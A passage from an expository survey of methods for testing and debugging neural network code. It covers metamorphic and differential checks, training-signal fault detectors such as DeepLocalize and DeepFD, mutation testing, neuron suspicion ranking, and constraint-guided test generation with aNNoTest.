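The ResNet errors were more varied and included a smaller training set, a changed loss function, and swapped training and test data. One error that the tests caught subtracts the penalty on large weights from the loss instead of adding it, which encourages the network to overfit. The tests missed all four errors in the file that defines the architecture and four in the other file. One architecture error pads the wrong dimension of the data and gives the network extra weights. The argument about colour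 order also applies to that larger network, so the relation still holds.

The ResNet result also depends on the threshold. Dwarakanath and colleagues report that any threshold between 5 and 9 catches the same number of errors. But two of the eight errors reached only 9.1, so a threshold of 10 would have missed them. A threshold below 4.8 would have raised a false alarm on correct code.

Retraining is also slow. One run on the full dataset took about 105 hours, so the researchers used a tenth of the pictures. Their 392 runs still took 163 days of computing time.

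### Proved relations and wishes

The robustness oracle resembles a metamorphic relation, since it also compares two answers without requiring the correct one. But the SVM relations follow from the training algorithm and must hold even if both answers are wrong. The robustness oracle tests for a desired property of the learned model, which a standard training algorithm doesn't guarantee.

A model can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. The brittle linear classifier with 100 weights gave its picture a score of 0.5. If a tester doubles or triples every input, the score becomes 1.0 or 1.5, as the scaling relation requires. But moving each input by 0.06 in the worst direction changes the answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The scaling result is evidence that the code adds and multiplies correctly, while the changed answer is evidence about the weights.

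Some of the metamorphic relations that researchers use have not been proved. Dwarakanath and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using the relation that a deep network should be more accurate than an SVM. This is a reasonable expectation, but a correct program can fail to meet it, for example if there is too little training data. Their own relations for retraining a ResNet are partly proved, since they rest on both a proof that suitable weights exist and experience of what training usually finds.

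Zhang and colleagues note that false alarms are rare in traditional software testing but common in machine learning, where reliable oracles are hard to get. Testing against a proved relation largely avoids this problem, but it does not show whether the model's answers are good.

### The same weights in two implementations

Differential testing can also check code if both programs use the same weights. DeepXplore compares models with different weights, so their answers can differ without any programming error. If a tester loads one set of weights into two separately written implementations, both should give nearly the same scores for any picture. Tiny differences are normal because computers round numbers and the two programs may add them in a different order.

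A larger difference means the programs compute different functions. At least one may contain an error, or they may follow different conventions, such as expecting the colour channels in a different order. The tester can then compare the outputs layer by layer and start looking for the cause at the first layer where they differ.

Running the same weights in two implementations can help explain why a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon". If both output "gibbon" with matching scores, an error in the code that runs the model is unlikely, unless both implementations share it, for instance by scaling the pixel values in the same wrong way. Agreement also doesn't rule out an error in the training program, because both implementations use the weights it produced.

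If only one implementation outputs "gibbon", the tester should compare the scores before concluding that the code is faulty. Many searches for adversarial examples stop as soon as the output changes, which can leave the picture so close to the boundary between two classes that a rounding difference changes the label.

CRADLE, a tool mentioned in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), checks deep learning libraries for bugs in a similar way. It runs models on different backends, the software that does a library's numerical work, and tracks where the results become abnormal.

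Training a separate model with each implementation is a weaker check. In *DeepLocalize*, Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) wrote simplified versions of Keras functions and trained 20 programs with both the original and simplified functions. Most results were close, and they attribute the small differences to additional optimisations in Keras. But one program ended with a loss of 49.70 in Keras and 3.38 in the simplified version, and another with 0.23 in Keras and no valid number in the simplified version. Different random starting weights, different optimisations or a programming error could cause such gaps. Loading identical weights into both versions would rule out the first cause.

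### Signs of trouble during training

Metamorphic relations and differential checks can reveal that the code has a mistake, but they usually don't identify it. Other methods look for clues in the numbers that a program produces during training. Wardat and colleagues' tool, DeepLocalize, applies fixed rules to these numbers after each batch of training examples.

| What DeepLocalize monitors | What it treats as a sign of a fault |
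|---|---|
| Mean of each layer's outputs, weights and weight changes | A value that is infinite or not a number; a mean of zero in at least a quarter of the iterations; no change over the last 50 iterations |
| Loss and accuracy | A value that is infinite or not a number; an accuracy of zero |
| Trend of loss and accuracy | No improvement in either for a long time |

If it finds one of these signs, it stops training and reports the kind of problem, usually with the layer and the stage of the calculation. If it finds none by the end of training, it reports that the model is correct.

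One program from Stack Overflow used an unsuitable loss function, and two of its layers had no activation function, the operation that a layer normally applies to its sums before passing them on. DeepLocalize took about two seconds to report a problem in the second layer during the backward calculation, which starts from the loss. Keras has its own checks that can stop such a run, but they do not identify the layer with the problem.

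Wardat and colleagues tested the tool on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected a fault in 34 of them, only two more than the Keras checks combined. Its main advantage was in locating faults. It located them in 21 programs, while the Keras checks located none. When it got the location wrong, it often named a different layer, because an error in one layer affects its neighbours. In one program the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, but the tool reported an error in the second layer's output.

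These rules can miss faults that leave the numbers looking normal. DeepLocalize missed faults in a program whose last layer turned every negative output into zero, and in another whose network trained properly but performed worse than a similar one. The rules could also miss a programming error that made a model more brittle without reducing its accuracy, since none of them measures robustness.

### Learning to recognise faults

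Fixed rules also need thresholds, such as how much the loss may fluctuate before the learning rate is judged too high, and it is hard to choose thresholds that suit every program. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFD*, train classifiers to make these judgements. They also argue for diagnosing the program rather than the trained network, because a developer who adjusts suspicious neurons until the failures disappear may overlook an unsuitable loss function that caused them.

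DeepFD works as follows:

1. Insert up to five types of fault into working programs. The types are an unsuitable loss function, optimiser (the method that updates the weights) or activation function, a wrong learning rate, and too few passes through the training data.
2. Train each altered program repeatedly, and count it as faulty only if its accuracy is significantly lower than the original's.
3. Record 20 signals during training, such as the loss and the number of times it rises, and summarise each with eight statistics, giving 160 numbers per run.
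4. Teach three standard classifiers to predict the inserted faults from these numbers.
5. Run the program under test, combine all the faults that the three classifiers report, and search the source code for the lines that set the suspicious items.

One test program trained a small network to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its accuracy stayed at around 50%. The learning rate and the loss function were unsuitable, and training was too short. DeepFD found all three faults and also flagged the activation functions. After repairs based on its report, the network reached 100% accuracy.

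On 52 faulty programs that it had not been trained on, DeepFD correctly diagnosed 27 (52%) and located a faulty line in 42%. Cao and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it named at least one of the program's faults. By their criteria, DeepLocalize located a fault in only 10% of the programs, far below the 21 out of 40 in its own evaluation, although *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that 34 of the 52 faults come from the DeepLocalize collection. In that earlier evaluation, Wardat and colleagues credited the tool for identifying the responsible layer or parameter, while Cao and colleagues also required the right type of fault.

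### How accurate newer methods are

Jahan and colleagues extended this approach in a tool called DEFault. They trained it on 14,652 altered programs covering seven categories of fault, and added features that describe the network's structure. They compared it with earlier tools on the same 52 programs. UMLAUT and AutoTrainer, like DeepLocalize, use fixed rules.

| Tool | Detected a fault | Named at least one fault correctly |
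|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainer | 23% | 19% |
| DeepLocalize | 69% | 13% |
| UMLAUT | 91% | 27% |
| DeepFD | 90% | 52% |
| DEFault | 94% | 63% |

All 52 programs are faulty, so a tool that always reported a fault would get a perfect score in the first column. In the second column, which is more informative, DEFault leads DeepFD by six programs. DEFault named the correct fault category for 92% of the altered programs held out from its own collection, so artificial faults are evidently easier to diagnose than the ones developers make.

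In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, the share of a program's faults that a tool identifies. DeepFD averaged 31% on 13 artificial and nine real faulty programs. But the developer's fix is often only one of several ways to improve a poor model. When Kim and colleagues searched for other changes that worked as well or better, and counted those as correct too, DeepFD's average rose to 61%. So even for a real programming mistake, there may be no single correct answer about where the fault lies.

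They also gave the programs to GPT-4, which diagnosed them without any of the training signals. It named 84% of the faults by the first measure and 91% by the second, but it suggested five to ten possible causes per program, and more than half were wrong even by the more generous measure. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures probably understate what language models can do.

*Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of 14,227 training runs, provides evidence that the way training signals change during a run reveals more about faults than their final values do. More seriously, the learned methods may recognise only the programs that contain faults, rather than the faults themselves.

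*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) used 5,542 training runs from 38 programs with inserted faults to test whether a simple classifier could identify which of four types of fault a program had. The classifier used data from the first five epochs of each run. Its accuracy was 46.9% when runs of the same program appeared in both its training and test data, but 27.9% on programs absent from its training data, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

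Two further tests support the explanation that the classifier had partly learned to recognise programs. Using the same signals, a classifier correctly identified which of the 38 programs had produced each run in 62% of cases, compared with less than 3% by chance. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer matched the individual runs. In a version of the task with six types of fault, this reduced accuracy only from 47% to 41%, because some types are more common in some programs than in others.

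The gap between familiar and new programs grew to 34 percentage points with DEFault's features and the more powerful kind of classifier it uses. This casts doubt on the much higher figures that come from altered versions of familiar programs. It doesn't directly contradict DeepFD's 52%, which Cao and colleagues measured on new programs but by the easier standard of finding one correct fault.

Some signals carry over to new programs. Jahan used a classifier to rank training runs by how likely their loss was to explode (exceed a million). After one pass through the data, it ranked an unstable run above a stable one about 92% of the time on programs it had not seen. Adding measurements of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights raised this to about 98%. However, 211 of the 219 unstable runs had already exploded during that first pass.

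## Tracing failing inputs back to a fault

DeepFD and similar tools diagnose a program by monitoring training. But a tester often has only the trained model and a set of images it misclassifies. To find out whether an error in the code caused these failures, the tester would need to know how a model trained by the same program without the error would classify the images.

Researchers can set up this comparison with mutation testing. They insert a known fault into a working program's code or training data, retrain, and check whether the tests distinguish the faulty version (the mutant) from the original. They assume that tests able to expose artificial faults can also expose real ones. To make the artificial faults more realistic, *DeepCrime* (2021) defines 35 ways of inserting them, based on three studies of faults in real deep learning systems. These methods include mislabelling or deleting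 some of the training data and changing the loss function.

### Why one pair of models is not enough

In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it, and one run of each is usually enough. Neural networks are harder to compare because training the same program twice on the same data usually produces two different models, whose accuracies differ slightly even without an inserted fault. Results on individual pictures are no more reliable, since Crawford and colleagues found that most of the smallest adversarial changes to an ordinary network's inputs hardly affected copies trained from different starting weights.

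Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore compare groups of models. They train 20 copies of the original and 20 of the mutant, and measure the accuracy of each copy on the test set. The tests kill the mutant if the difference between the two groups is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and its size is not negligible. One common measure of size is Cohen's $d$,

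$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{original}} - \bar{a}_{\text{mutant}}}{s},$$

where each $\bar{a}$ is a group's average accuracy and $s$ is the typical spread within a group.

The accuracies in this table are invented, with five copies of each version instead of 20.

| Copy | Original | With fault A | With fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
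| 4 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Average | 99.00% | 98.98% | 98.40% |

Someone who trained only the first copies would conclude that fault A lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. With only the second copies, they would conclude that it improves the model. Over all five copies, $d$ is about 0.1, which is negligible, so the tests do not kill this mutant.

Every copy with fault B scores below every original. If the fault had no effect, all 252 ways of dividing the ten accuracies into two groups of five would be equally likely, and only two of them separate the groups completely, so $p$ is about 0.008. The averages differ by only 0.6 points, but $d$ is about 3.8, so the tests kill the mutant easily.

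This criterion applies to the test set as a whole. For a single picture, researchers calculate a killing probability, the share of retrained pairs in which the original classifies the picture correctly and the mutant does not. If this happens in three of five pairs, the killing probability is 0.6.

### Generating inputs for faults that the tests missed

If a test set fails to kill a mutant, it would probably also miss a similar real fault. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) generates additional inputs to fill such gaps. The researchers studied an MNIST classifier and a network that predicts gaze direction from a computer-generated picture of an eye. The original test sets were already very good at killing mutants, so the researchers weakened them first. For MNIST, they kept only the 4,813 test images that the network classified with full confidence.

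The weakened sets failed to kill 71 digit mutants and 38 gaze mutants. Most of these were probably harmless, since even their training data could kill only 29 of the 109. A training program can therefore contain a mistake that causes no failing inputs.

DeepMetis searches for inputs that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant gets wrong. For digits, it starts with training images and repeatedly makes small changes to the curves that form each digit. It scores each new image by running five retrained copies of the mutant and adding up their margins. A copy's margin is its confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the highest-scoring other class, or −1 if its answer is wrong. Lower totals are better. The search also rewards images that differ from those already found.

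Riccio and colleagues measured how often the enlarged test sets killed the mutants, giving partial credit when a fault had adjustable severity. The digit score rose from 2% to 89% with an average of 19 new images per mutant. The gaze score rose from 29% to 68%, but this took 517 new images. It reached only 40% when a single copy of the mutant guided the search.

The digit faults were severe. One deleted about 90% of the training data and another stopped training after a single pass, so these results are weak evidence about subtle coding mistakes. The researchers also ran DLFuzz, which searches for ordinary adversarial examples, on the digit mutants. It did almost as well, reaching 85%, but with 91 images per mutant, which would take people much longer to label.

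Riccio and colleagues also tested the new inputs on faults that had not been used to generate them. The enlarged test sets killed these unseen mutants in 82% of the attempts. This is good for detection but makes diagnosis harder. If the same inputs detect wrong labels, a poor learning rate and a missing activation function, a developer cannot tell from their failure which of the three to correct.

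### Whether inserted faults resemble real ones

Mutation testing of ordinary programs relies on two hypotheses. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to it resemble their mistakes. The other is that tests that catch simple errors also catch complex ones. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues that neither carries over straightforwardly to machine learning.

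Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked the resemblance on 86 real faults for which they had a corrected version. They excluded faults that only crash the program. For each fault, they trained five copies of the faulty version, the corrected version and many mutants of the corrected version. They then calculated the killing probability of each test input $t$ for the mutant, $m_t$, and for the real fault, $f_t$, and compared them in two ways:

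$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}.$$

Coupling is high if the inputs that detect the mutant also detect the real fault. High overlap also requires that the inputs that detect the real fault detect the mutant. Suppose three pictures detect a mutant with probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The smaller probabilities for each picture add up to 1.0. Coupling divides this by the sum of the mutant's probabilities, giving 1.0/1.4, or 0.71. Overlap divides it by the sum of the larger probabilities for each picture, giving 1.0/2.2, or 0.45. The third picture lowers the overlap because it detects only the real fault.

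Ahmed and colleagues found that faults inserted before training resembled real faults more closely than direct changes to trained weights did. The inserted faults had an equal or higher typical overlap for 64 of the 86 real faults. Changing trained weights takes about 60 to 150 times less computation, according to earlier studies, because it avoids retraining. However, *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods of changing trained weights often produce mutants whose behaviour varies from one training run to the next.

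Even the mutants that better imitated real faults did not match them closely. Most kinds of fault inserted before training had a typical coupling above 0.5, but their overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The coupling figures may also overstate the resemblance. A real fault that ruins a model makes it fail on nearly every input, including those that detect a mutant, so coupling is high for any mutant. With so little overlap, a developer could not reliably identify a real fault by matching its failing inputs to those of a known mutant.

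Faults in the data, such as missing values and duplicates, were especially hard to imitate. For a few programs, the comparison was impossible because the models were too accurate. One faulty program produced a model that scored 100% on its tests, as did the corrected version, so no test input could reveal the fault through a wrong answer.

### A bias that small changes cannot show

An inserted fault is easier to recognise if it has a visible effect. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) taught networks to rely on the wrong feature. They trained one network on several hundred pictures labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whichever building the picture showed. They confirmed on separate pictures that the network had learned the bias.

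They then generated 200 tests for each of eight biased networks. Each test started with a generated picture that the network classified correctly. The search altered visible features, such as shapes and colours, until the network gave the other answer. The researchers looked at the original and altered pictures and counted a test as revealing the fault if the relevant feature had changed in the expected direction, for example from a clear sky to a cloudy one.

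| Classes, and the irrelevant feature the network learned to use | Tests revealing the fault, first class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp or volcano: strength of the colours | 94% | 88% |
| Palace or castle: clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Orange or lemon: leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screwdriver or ballpoint pen: direction of slope | 21% | 9% |

These percentages would be more convincing beside the same count for an unbiased network, since it might also respond to clouds if its training pictures of castles often included them. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some of the percentages are low because the image generator rarely makes certain pictures, such as lemons surrounded by leaves.

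For tests that change pixels by tiny amounts, they give the corresponding figure as 0%. They deduced this figure, rather than measuring it, from the fact that a change too small to see cannot turn a clear sky cloudy. Small changes could still make the biased network call a palace a castle, but the failing picture would differ from the original only by faint noise, so nothing in it would lead a developer to suspect the sky.

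Dunn and colleagues also checked whether pixel-level and feature-level tests expose the same weakness in networks without an inserted bias. They generated both kinds of test for EfficientNet-B4, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, and gave them to two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. Those networks answered 56% and 53% of the pixel-level tests correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the feature-level tests. Adversarial training had apparently helped much more against pixel changes than against feature changes. The size of the gap is uncertain because an earlier human study found that about a fifth of the feature-level tests no longer had their original label, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right.

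### A thousand failures with one cause

Suppose a classifier mislabels any picture that is slightly too dark. A tester can produce a thousand failing pictures from that one weakness by varying the scene and the amount of darkening. Yuan, Wang and Su explain in *See the Forest, not Trees* that if the model's boundary between two classes is in the wrong place, every picture between it and the correct boundary fails, and even a tiny region of this kind contains countless possible pictures.

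They propose counting erroneous properties instead. If changing the brightness can cause a failure, brightness counts once, no matter how many pictures fail. To test the idea, they prepared 1,988 transformations for each of eight networks, including rotations, artistic styles and changes such as opening an animal's mouth. Every transformation could cause at least one failure.

Using more transformations did not produce more failing pictures, so the number of failures was a poor measure of how many weaknesses the tests had reached. The usual search methods kept reusing transformations that had already caused failures, and still missed some properties after 10,000 rounds. Yuan and colleagues then stopped the search from reusing those transformations, and it found every property, usually in fewer than twice as many rounds as there were properties.

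An erroneous property is a more useful unit than a failing picture, but it is not a fault either, because one unsuitable training setting might make a network sensitive to hundreds of properties. The number of properties also depends on how finely the tester divides them, for instance whether the tester treats opening the mouth and turning the head as one property or two.

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) groups similar failures. It uses a generative model that describes each picture with a short list of numbers. It changes those numbers slightly, collects the resulting pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and groups those whose numbers are close together. People then look at ten pictures from each group. If the classifier is wrong on more than half of them, the group counts as a single bug and all its pictures get the same label.

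Defuse reduced up to 50,000 failing pictures per classifier to 19 groups for handwritten digits, six for house numbers and eight for traffic signs. These totals exclude very small groups, so they are not a full count of the classifiers' weaknesses. In one group, the handwritten-digit classifier classified thin 6s as 1s. The traffic-sign classifier mistook certain 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs. Some failures may be spurious, since people agreed less often about the digits in these groups (79%) than about the other generated digits (87%).

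### Ranking neurons by suspicion

Grouping failures describes what goes wrong, but not where the cause is. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, look for it among the neurons, using formulas borrowed from ordinary debugging. One of these formulas, Tarantula, gives a neuron the score

$$\frac{a_f / F}{a_f / F + a_p / P},$$

where the neuron is active in $a_f$ of $F$ failing tests and $a_p$ of $P$ passing tests. Take an invented network with 100 failing and 900 passing tests. A neuron that is active in 80 failing tests and 90 passing ones scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. Another that is active in 80% of both kinds scores only 0.5.

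Eniser and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that training has not set the neuron's weights properly. But the score only measures how strongly the neuron's activity is associated with failures. A neuron that correctly responds to thin pen strokes will get a high score if most of the failing digits are thin, even if the mistake happens later in the network.

DeepFault also treats the neurons that receive the picture as correct by construction and ranks only those in the middle layers. If the code scales the pixel values wrongly, the network receives bad numbers, but DeepFault can only flag neurons in later layers. Someone who adjusted the suspicious weights might compensate for the wrong scaling without noticing it, a danger Cao and colleagues warn about.

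### When retraining removes the failures

Developers more often repair a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the failing pictures with their correct labels. When Slack and colleagues did this with their groups of digits, accuracy on new pictures from the same groups rose from 29.1% to 96.4%, and accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 98.3% to 99.1%. Fine-tuning on failing pictures without grouping them reached only 58.3% accuracy on the same groups.

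This result shows that the network could classify those digits and that more examples were enough to teach it, but not that a lack of examples was the original cause. If a mistake in the loading code discarded nine-tenths of the training pictures, fine-tuning on the failures would replace some of the lost data, and the failures might disappear while the loading code remained wrong. They would return the next time somebody trained a model from scratch.

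Fine-tuning can also make some failures more common. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their eight networks on all the failing pictures they had found. The average loss fell for every network, but each became more fragile to about 30% of the transformations. Before fine-tuning, the most damaging transformation for each network caused a failure in an average of 81.2% of random attempts, and the most damaging one afterwards did so in 93.0%.

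The cause is that the average weights each transformation by its number of failing pictures. In an invented example, 900 failing pictures come from rotation and 100 from changes of brightness, all with a loss of 1. If fine-tuning lowers the loss for rotation to 0.5 but raises it for brightness to 2, the average over all the pictures falls to 0.65, while an average that counts the two transformations equally rises to 1.25. When Yuan and colleagues gave every transformation equal weight, the worst failure rate dropped to 62.3%, and the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

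Failures that survive retraining may come from bad labels or too small a network, so they do not prove that the code is wrong. A better test is to correct the suspected line of code and change nothing else. The developer trains several copies of the network with the correction and several without it, on the same data, and runs the failing pictures through all of them. The uncorrected copies are needed because some failures are specific to one set of weights and would disappear after any retraining. If the failures persist only in the uncorrected copies, the error very probably contributed to them.

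The suspected fault may still not be the only explanation, since other changes can improve a faulty program as much as the developer's own correction. In a 2025 study of diagnosis and repair tools by Kim and colleagues, a random search through possible settings often did better than AutoTrainer, which looks for known symptoms and applies a matching remedy. If arbitrary changes can repair a model as well as a tool that diagnoses it first, a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. AutoTrainer's successes are also hard to interpret because it continues training the faulty model instead of starting again, and the additional training may account for some of the improvement.

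GPT-4 was the best at both locating and repairing faults, and its repair score was 82% higher than the next best tool's. Kim and colleagues had expected language models to do well because developers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a model trained on large amounts of code can recognise. Because GPT-4 worked from the program rather than a set of failing pictures, it can find a real mistake that is unrelated to the failures the developer was investigating.

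## Validity constraints on program inputs

A developer who suspects a coding mistake can test the code directly instead of starting from misclassified pictures. The functions that build and train a network are ordinary Python code, so a tool can call them with random arguments and check for crashes. This requires no labels or trained model, and a crash at least gives the developer a place in the code to start from. But many of the crashes will be spurious, because a tool with no information about a function often calls it in ways that no sensible caller would.

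### Why random arguments crash correct code

Python does not require programmers to declare argument types. They can add type hints, but these are too coarse for neural network code, which mostly handles arrays of numbers. For example, a hint can specify that an image's shape is three integers, but not that the first integer is at least 20 or that the permitted values of one argument depend on another.

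*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses PyTorch's function for adding two arrays as an example of this second kind of constraint. The function compares the two shapes from the last dimension backwards. At each position the sizes must be equal, or one of them must be 1 or missing. Arrays of shape (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) can therefore be added, but arrays of shape (3, 4) and (2, 4) cause an error, even though all four arrays have the same type.

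Rezaalipour and Furia tried Pynguin, a general test generator for Python, on a module of PyTorch's vision library that includes type hints. Pynguin produced 19 tests and reported 13 failures, none of which was a real error. Ten of the failing tests called a function with invalid arguments, and in the other three the function correctly raised an exception. Two of the six passing tests were also invalid, for a total of 12 invalid tests. After describing the permitted arguments by hand, Rezaalipour and Furia used their own tool, aNNoTest, to generate 11 tests for the same module, all of which were valid and passed. Neither tool found an error in the module, so the comparison only covers false alarms.

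A single module is a small sample, and newer results are less extreme. In *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries*, Krodinger, Hajdari and colleagues (2025) had two people check 268 Pynguin tests from 20 modules of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both judged that 72 tests (27%) violated the documented constraints.

### The arguments that DenseNet accepts

DenseNet, the library with the faulty division, has one main function, which takes ten arguments and has only 34 lines of code. The function first checks some of the arguments and raises an exception if, for example, the caller gives no number of classes or a compression value outside the permitted range. If `dense_layers` is −1, it calculates the number of layers from the depth, and the division error occurs in this calculation. It then assembles the network from Keras components and returns it untrained.

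Rezaalipour and Furia described the valid arguments in ten short annotations, one per argument, placed directly above the function.

| Argument | What it sets | Values the annotation allows |
|---|---|---|
| `input_shape` | Size of the pictures and number of colour channels | Three integers: 20 to 70, 20 to 70, and 1 to 3 |
| `dense_blocks` | Number of blocks of layers | 2 to 5 |
| `dense_layers` | Layers in each block | −1, an integer from 1 to 5, or a list of two to five integers, each from 2 to 5 |
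| `growth_rate` | How much each layer adds to the network's width | 1 to 20 |
| `nb_classes` | Number of classes | 2 to 22 |
| `dropout_rate` | Share of values that training randomly sets to zero | Between 0 and 1, excluding both |
| `bottleneck` | Whether to add narrower intermediate layers | True or false |
| `compression` | How far to narrow the network between blocks | Above 0, up to and including 1 |
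| `weight_decay` | Strength of the penalty on large weights | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| `depth` | Total number of layers | 10 to 100 |

An eleventh annotation covers two arguments at once. If `dense_layers` is a list, it must have as many entries as there are blocks.

With these annotations, aNNoTest generated and ran 36 tests in 53 seconds. All 36 were valid, and the only failure was caused by the division error, so the developer has no false alarms to sort through. Pynguin generated eight tests for the same function, all invalid, and none triggered the error. With type hints it generated five tests, four of them invalid, and still missed the error.

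The ranges came from the code, since the project has little documentation. Rezaalipour and Furia recommend looking first at how the rest of the project calls a function, then at the function's own checks, and then at the calls it makes to Keras and to other functions in the project. An example in DenseNet's instructions passes the shape (28, 28, 1), which suggests that the shape should be three integers. The function's checks give the exact range for `compression`, and one of its Keras calls suggests the range for `weight_decay`.

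### Building valid arguments instead of searching for them

The annotations include range constraints and preconditions. A range constraint limits a single argument, as in most rows of the table, and can also describe the shape of an array or the entries of a list. A precondition is a true-or-false expression that may involve several arguments, such as the rule about the length of the list.

The third kind, a custom generator, is a function that builds a complicated argument. One function in a project called GANS takes a partly built Keras network as its argument, which no range of numbers can describe. Another function in the project already builds a suitable network just before calling this one. Rezaalipour and Furia moved the code that builds the network into a separate function, annotated that function's arguments in the usual way, and had aNNoTest use its output. They made all their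 custom generators from existing code in this way.

It might seem simpler to write every constraint as a precondition, draw arguments at random and discard the invalid ones. The trouble is that valid combinations are extremely rare. Suppose a tool draws three integers between 1 and 1,000 for DenseNet's `input_shape`. The annotation allows 51 values for each of the first two and three values for the last, so the chance of a valid shape is

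$$\frac{51}{1000} \times \frac{51}{1000} \times \frac{3}{1000} \approx 0.0000078,$$

or about one in 128,000, and the tool still has to draw nine other arguments. Deal, a Python library that generates tests in this way, did not produce a single valid input for DenseNet or for any of the other example functions that Rezaalipour and Furia tried. Removing some of the most complex constraints did not help.

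aNNoTest instead translates each range into instructions for Hypothesis, a library for property-based testing. In this kind of testing, the tester describes a set of inputs and a property that should hold for all of them, and the library draws examples and looks for a violation. Here the property is simply that the function does not crash. Hypothesis draws the first number of `input_shape` from 20 to 70 in the first place, so it has nothing to discard.

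Hypothesis still discards draws that fail a precondition, but by then few do. If it chose −1, an integer and a list equally often for `dense_layers`, and every list length and number of blocks were equally likely, a quarter of the lists would have the right length. Three quarters of all draws would then satisfy the precondition.

Another way to avoid waste is to convert every random value into a permitted one. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, had a language model write such conversions for functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Their fuzzer produces raw bytes. If a function supports 12 types of number and the first byte is 19, the conversion divides 19 by 12 and uses the remainder, 7, to select a type. Every possible byte therefore selects a supported type. The approach found 42 new bugs in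 the two libraries, and developers had fixed eight of them when the paper appeared.

### How many errors the tests found

Rezaalipour and Furia evaluated aNNoTest in two experiments, both based on an earlier survey of bugs in neural network projects. In the first, they tried to annotate two projects completely. In the second, they looked for known bugs in 19 projects, including older versions of the same two.

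| | Two projects, annotated throughout | 19 projects, annotated around known bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations written | 330 | 145 |
| Real bugs found | 50 | 94, of which 63 were already known |
| False positives | 6 | 0 |

The first experiment better shows what a developer could expect, because the annotators did not know where the bugs were. Of the 56 reported crashes, 50 (89%) were real bugs. One of these came from code that used an old name for a part of Keras, although the project claimed to support the newer version. At least one of the six false positives came from the testing environment, not from invalid arguments. A test could not create a file, but the function worked when Rezaalipour and Furia ran it by hand with the same arguments.

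The second experiment used 81 known bugs that could be reproduced as crashes. The function containing each bug was annotated until the tests could reach the faulty line. The tests reproduced 63 of the bugs, or 78%. That is a fair measure of whether the annotations can describe the inputs that trigger real bugs, but a developer who doesn't know where to look would probably find fewer.

The 63 bugs are also unevenly spread across projects. One project of 286 lines accounts for 24 of them. Another 12 come from three projects in which aNNoTest tested no functions, so constraints on arguments can't have helped find them. aNNoTest presumably found these 12 by running code outside any function, which takes no arguments.

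Incomplete constraints rarely caused the tests to miss a bug. Of the 18 bugs that the tests did not reproduce, six were in code that runs only when someone starts the file as a script, and four could not be reached because the program crashed earlier. There was only one bug for which Rezaalipour and Furia could not work out which arguments were valid.

Writing the annotations for a function took them 10 to 15 minutes on average, including the time needed to understand unfamiliar code. They consider this comparable to writing tests by hand, which requires the same knowledge. In three modules of PyTorch's vision library, 88 lines of annotations led to tests that covered 80% of the code's branches. The developers' own tests for those modules had 597 lines and covered only 50% on average, partly because one module had no tests.

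### When a constraint is wrong

A constraint that is too loose allows invalid arguments and brings back spurious crashes. For example, if the annotation for `input_shape` started at 10, aNNoTest would report failures for images that DenseNet was not designed to handle.

A constraint that is too narrow is more dangerous because nobody sees its effect. DenseNet's default for `dropout_rate` is `None`, which switches dropout off, but the published annotation allows only numbers between 0 and 1. The tests therefore never use the default setting, and an error that occurs only without dropout would go unnoticed. Similarly, the upper limits exclude pictures 224 pixels wide, which DenseNet would presumably accept.

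A function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values, but it sometimes returned negative ones when the requested average was 100 million or more. A tester who considered such averages unrealistic and capped them at a million would probably have missed this bug. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent found it and that NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

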